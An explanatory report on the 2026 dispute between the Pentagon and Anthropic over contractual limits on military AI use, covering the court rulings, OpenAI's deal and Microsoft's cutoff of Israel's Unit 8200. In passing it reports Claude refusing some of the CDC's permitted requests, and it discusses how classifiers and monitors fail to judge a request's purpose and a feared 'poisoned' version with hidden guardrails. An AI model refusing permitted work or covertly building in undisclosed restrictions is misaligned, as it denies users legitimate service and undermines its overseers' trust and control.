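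## Can suppliers enforce limits on how armed forces use their AI?

A contract can bind the buyer as well as the supplier. AI companies sell their models with policies that forbid some uses, and an army that accepts the policy has promised to follow it. In February 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how far that promise can be enforced.

### From agreement to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawn mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis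 of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the military use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the supplier's own policy forbids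 it.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later.

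### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's main argument is that the armed forces should be run by officials appointed by an elected president, not by a company nobody elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon also worried that a commander facing incoming missiles could not wait for a company's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, recalled Anthropic's leaders suggesting in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to request an exception. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. On this view, a company that dislikes the terms should decline the business.

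Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on what it knew about how its models fail. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier.

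The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should decide, but limiting use to what is "lawful" excludes less than it seems to. No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general, and the directive that governs them is department policy, which the department can waive or rewrite. A clause that allows every lawful use therefore leaves much of the decision to the same officials who want the weapon. Independent tests could settle Anthropic's claim about reliability, and the claim matters more when the department is cutting its testing staff.

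### Two designations and two courts

A supply chain risk designation lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the Pentagon signed two designation letters on the same day, one under Section 3252, a Pentagon law from 2011, and one under Section 4713, part of a 2018 law that applies across federal procurement. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March.

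Defence contractors had to follow instructions that kept changing. Hegseth's announcement banned them from any commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately, even for work unrelated to the military. The formal letter under Section 3252, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, covered only national security systems. The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products and told officials to include the ban in all defence contracts. Later in March, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* suspended the general ban and the Section 3252 designation. The other designation stayed in force because the appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department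 of War*. Contractors could therefore keep using Claude for civilian customers but risked trouble if they used it in military work.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that it covers covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, such as explaining why milder measures would not work. Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March that a deal was "very close", which made the Pentagon's stated fear less credible. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

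On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered necessary and permitted by contract, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On the free speech claim, the court found that Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its criticism, led to the designation (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she called Hegseth's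 decision a "spectacular overreach", while Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

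Even if Anthropic won completely in court, it would not gain a way to enforce its limits. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may lawfully choose any supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic, and no judge has ordered the military to respect a usage policy. The courts are deciding how severely the government may treat a company that refuses its demands, which affects whether the next company will be willing to refuse.

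### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the designation. Like Anthropic, it claimed to have red lines on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Anthropic wanted the contract itself to prohibit these uses, while OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the government interprets.

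OpenAI says that the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Outsiders cannot tell how this would work without the full text. If the Pentagon rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, as President Trump ordered it to do in June, officials would have to follow the new version as policy and the old one as a contract term. It is not clear who would notice if they followed only the new one.

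After a public backlash and a boycott by some users, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on 2 March. The new text opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to monitor Americans within the United States. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use the company's services without a new agreement.

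Tillipman finds two weak points in the wording. One is the phrase about applicable laws, which could mean that the term prohibits nothing the government considers legal. The other is the word "intentionally". If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and got back profiles of forty Americans, the Pentagon could argue that nobody broke the term, because the analyst did not set out to monitor Americans. A definition of domestic surveillance that covered such by-products would fix much of this, but the published text has none.

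### Why contract remedies come too late

Suppose OpenAI learned of the forty profiles and believed they broke the agreement. Tillipman's analysis shows what would happen next.

1. The Pentagon would interpret the term first. It would decide whether the use was lawful and carry on if it thought so, and at that moment nobody else would be in a position to overrule it.
2. The company would have to complain afterwards. Under an ordinary federal contract, the Contract Disputes Act usually requires a contractor to keep working while it pursues a claim, which may take months or years.
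3. If it won, the remedy would usually be money.

Compensating the supplier is a poor remedy here because the people in the profiles bear the harm. The supplier loses hardly any money when the army uses a model for something forbidden, and may even earn more from the extra use.

The outcome depends even more on negotiation under an Other Transaction agreement, the flexible type of defence contract that Anthropic signed in 2025. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements, so the parties have only the dispute procedures and termination rights they wrote in. A company in a strong bargaining position could in principle demand the right to suspend service during a dispute, a stronger protection than the ordinary rules offer. A company that negotiates in a few days, as OpenAI did, is less likely to get that right. OpenAI has not disclosed which type of contract it signed.

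When a model reaches the military inside a contractor's product, as Claude did in Palantir's Maven system, the developer might have a legal claim against the contractor but not against the military.

The supplier's last resort is to end the contract, but this cannot undo a past strike or search and may not stop future use. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

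### Blocking a request before it runs

A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can refuse a request before anyone acts on the answer, which a contract term cannot do. OpenAI emphasizes this safeguard most. It describes its deployment as cloud-only, with a "safety stack" of software and staff that it controls. Classifiers, smaller models that sort requests into permitted and forbidden kinds, check how the military uses the system, and employees with security clearances stay involved. Tillipman thinks this arrangement may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement.

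The safety stack has at least two limits. First, a classifier can process a request but often can't determine its purpose. If an officer asks for a summary of a person's movements, the wording may be the same whether the person is a foreign agent or an American protester, unless the data shows which. Second, the published terms do not settle what happens legally if the safety stack blocks something that "any lawful use" would permit. In his memo, Hegseth tells the department to prefer models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman seems to expect little deference from the government. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped the government would put up with the safety stack because the models were good.

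### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In August the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company said its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

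Microsoft did this without reading the unit's files, relying instead on its own business records, which showed what the customer was using but not what the recordings contained. Microsoft had these records all along, yet a review it published in May 2025 found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Journalists supplied the information that the records lacked, and protests by Microsoft's employees gave the company a further reason to act.

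The withdrawal was narrow, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including for cybersecurity. Unit 8200 also seems to have been ready for it. According to the Guardian, the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft therefore stopped the unit from breaking its terms on Microsoft's computers, but the surveillance could probably continue elsewhere after an expensive and hurried move.

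### When the model runs on the customer's network

Anthropic could not have done what Microsoft did, because on classified systems it only delivered the model, and the government and its contractors ran it. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the military's requests, could not change or shut down a model already in use, and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. The military's version of Claude has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. In practice, the red lines that caused the dispute were promises that Anthropic had no way to check.

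OpenAI's agreement therefore has weaker wording than the one Anthropic wanted, but it may give the supplier more control if the safety stack works as OpenAI describes. The table compares what a supplier can do under different arrangements.

| Where the software runs | What the supplier can see | What it can stop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the supplier's servers | Requests, if the contract allows it to look | A single request or all access | OpenAI's agreement, as the company describes it |
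| Customer's data and software on a rented cloud | Which services the customer uses, and how much | Those services | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
| Closed model on a government network | Almost nothing | Only the supply of new versions | Claude on classified systems |
| Open-weight model on any machine | Nothing | Nothing | ChatBIT |

Training is one of two ways suppliers can still influence a model after it moves to a closed network, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will often refuse them wherever it runs. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Trained refusals can therefore hinder government work, but they sometimes block users they weren't meant to stop. The Pentagon also tests each new model before accepting it and can reject one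 that refuses too much.

The supplier can also withhold new versions. A deployed Claude model does not change, so the military has to install a newly trained one to get improvements. Because the leading model changes every few months, a military that loses access to new versions soon falls behind. But withholding them works slowly and affects permitted uses as much as forbidden ones.

The Pentagon came to fear this kind of technical control. Michael first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it had no such access, the government's lawyers argued that it might "poison" a future version. Lawfare describes the concern as being about undisclosed guardrails built into the product. Lin found no basis for it that was specific to Anthropic, since many software suppliers could hide something in an update, but the appeals court found the fear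 reasonable. If that ruling stands, the government could treat any real technical control a supplier has over a military system as grounds to exclude that supplier.

### Will another supplier agree?

The most common objection to supplier limits is that they achieve nothing, because a competitor will take the work. OpenAI's announcement within hours supports this objection. Altman made the same point about OpenAI's own limits, predicting that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

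Signing a new supplier was much quicker than removing the old one. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's estimate on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including all of Maven "months ago". *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained it. The removal took a little over seven months, and the military was using Claude in the war with Iran for part of that time.

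The operational effect of the change is harder to determine. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok far faster. Both men have reasons to play down any loss, and neither offered measurements. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. However, the official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is not a fair test of the models.

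Anthropic's refusal caused a delay, but another refusal is unlikely to cause as long a delay. Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model and now wants several, so the next supplier to refuse will be easier to replace. A supplier has the most bargaining power while the customer depends on it, but using that power gives the customer a strong reason to end the dependence.

Cyber operations may be an exception. In April, with one designation still in force, news reports indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. The government was apparently willing to make exceptions for a model it could not easily get elsewhere, though a supplier's advantage of that kind may last only months.

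Refusing is expensive for the supplier too. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50–100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The injunction prevented much of this, and the boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. A smaller company with mostly military customers might not survive a similar dispute. If all the leading developers refused the same uses, the Pentagon could not switch from one to another. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers sold to the Pentagon anyway. A formal agreement among competitors not to sell could also raise antitrust problems.

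### The case for a statute

Tillipman concludes that contracts are the wrong place to decide questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting. A contract binds only those who sign it, and the parties can change it in private. The public learned of OpenAI's amendments from an executive's posts on social media. A statute would apply to every supplier and every model, including models the government builds itself, and Congress would have to debate it in public.

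Setting the limits in law would answer the best arguments on both sides. The Pentagon could not complain that unelected executives were making policy, because elected legislators would be making it. Anthropic worries that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, which only legislators can properly fix. Companies that set limits would also no longer lose business to competitors that don't, since the same use would be illegal whoever supplied the model.

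Breaches could stay hidden even after a law is passed, because military AI often runs on classified networks and the people affected may never learn that a model was involved. A useful statute would need to define its terms, so that "surveillance" covers the forty unintended profiles, and require logs that an inspector general or a congressional committee can read. It might also let a supplier report a suspected breach without losing its contracts. But a rule written for today's unreliable models could be too strict in a few years, and Congress is slow to amend defence laws.

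So far Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on its autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees when it changes its directive on these weapons. The act for 2025 requires annual reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and fields. It also makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action. The Senate Armed Services Committee's text of June 2026 would go further by requiring human supervision of autonomous weapons. None of these measures covers the other half of the dispute, the use of AI to watch Americans. The Fourth Amendment and existing surveillance laws still bind the government whatever its contracts say, but the government's own lawyers will largely be the first to decide how those laws apply to a model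 that can assemble a profile from scattered data.
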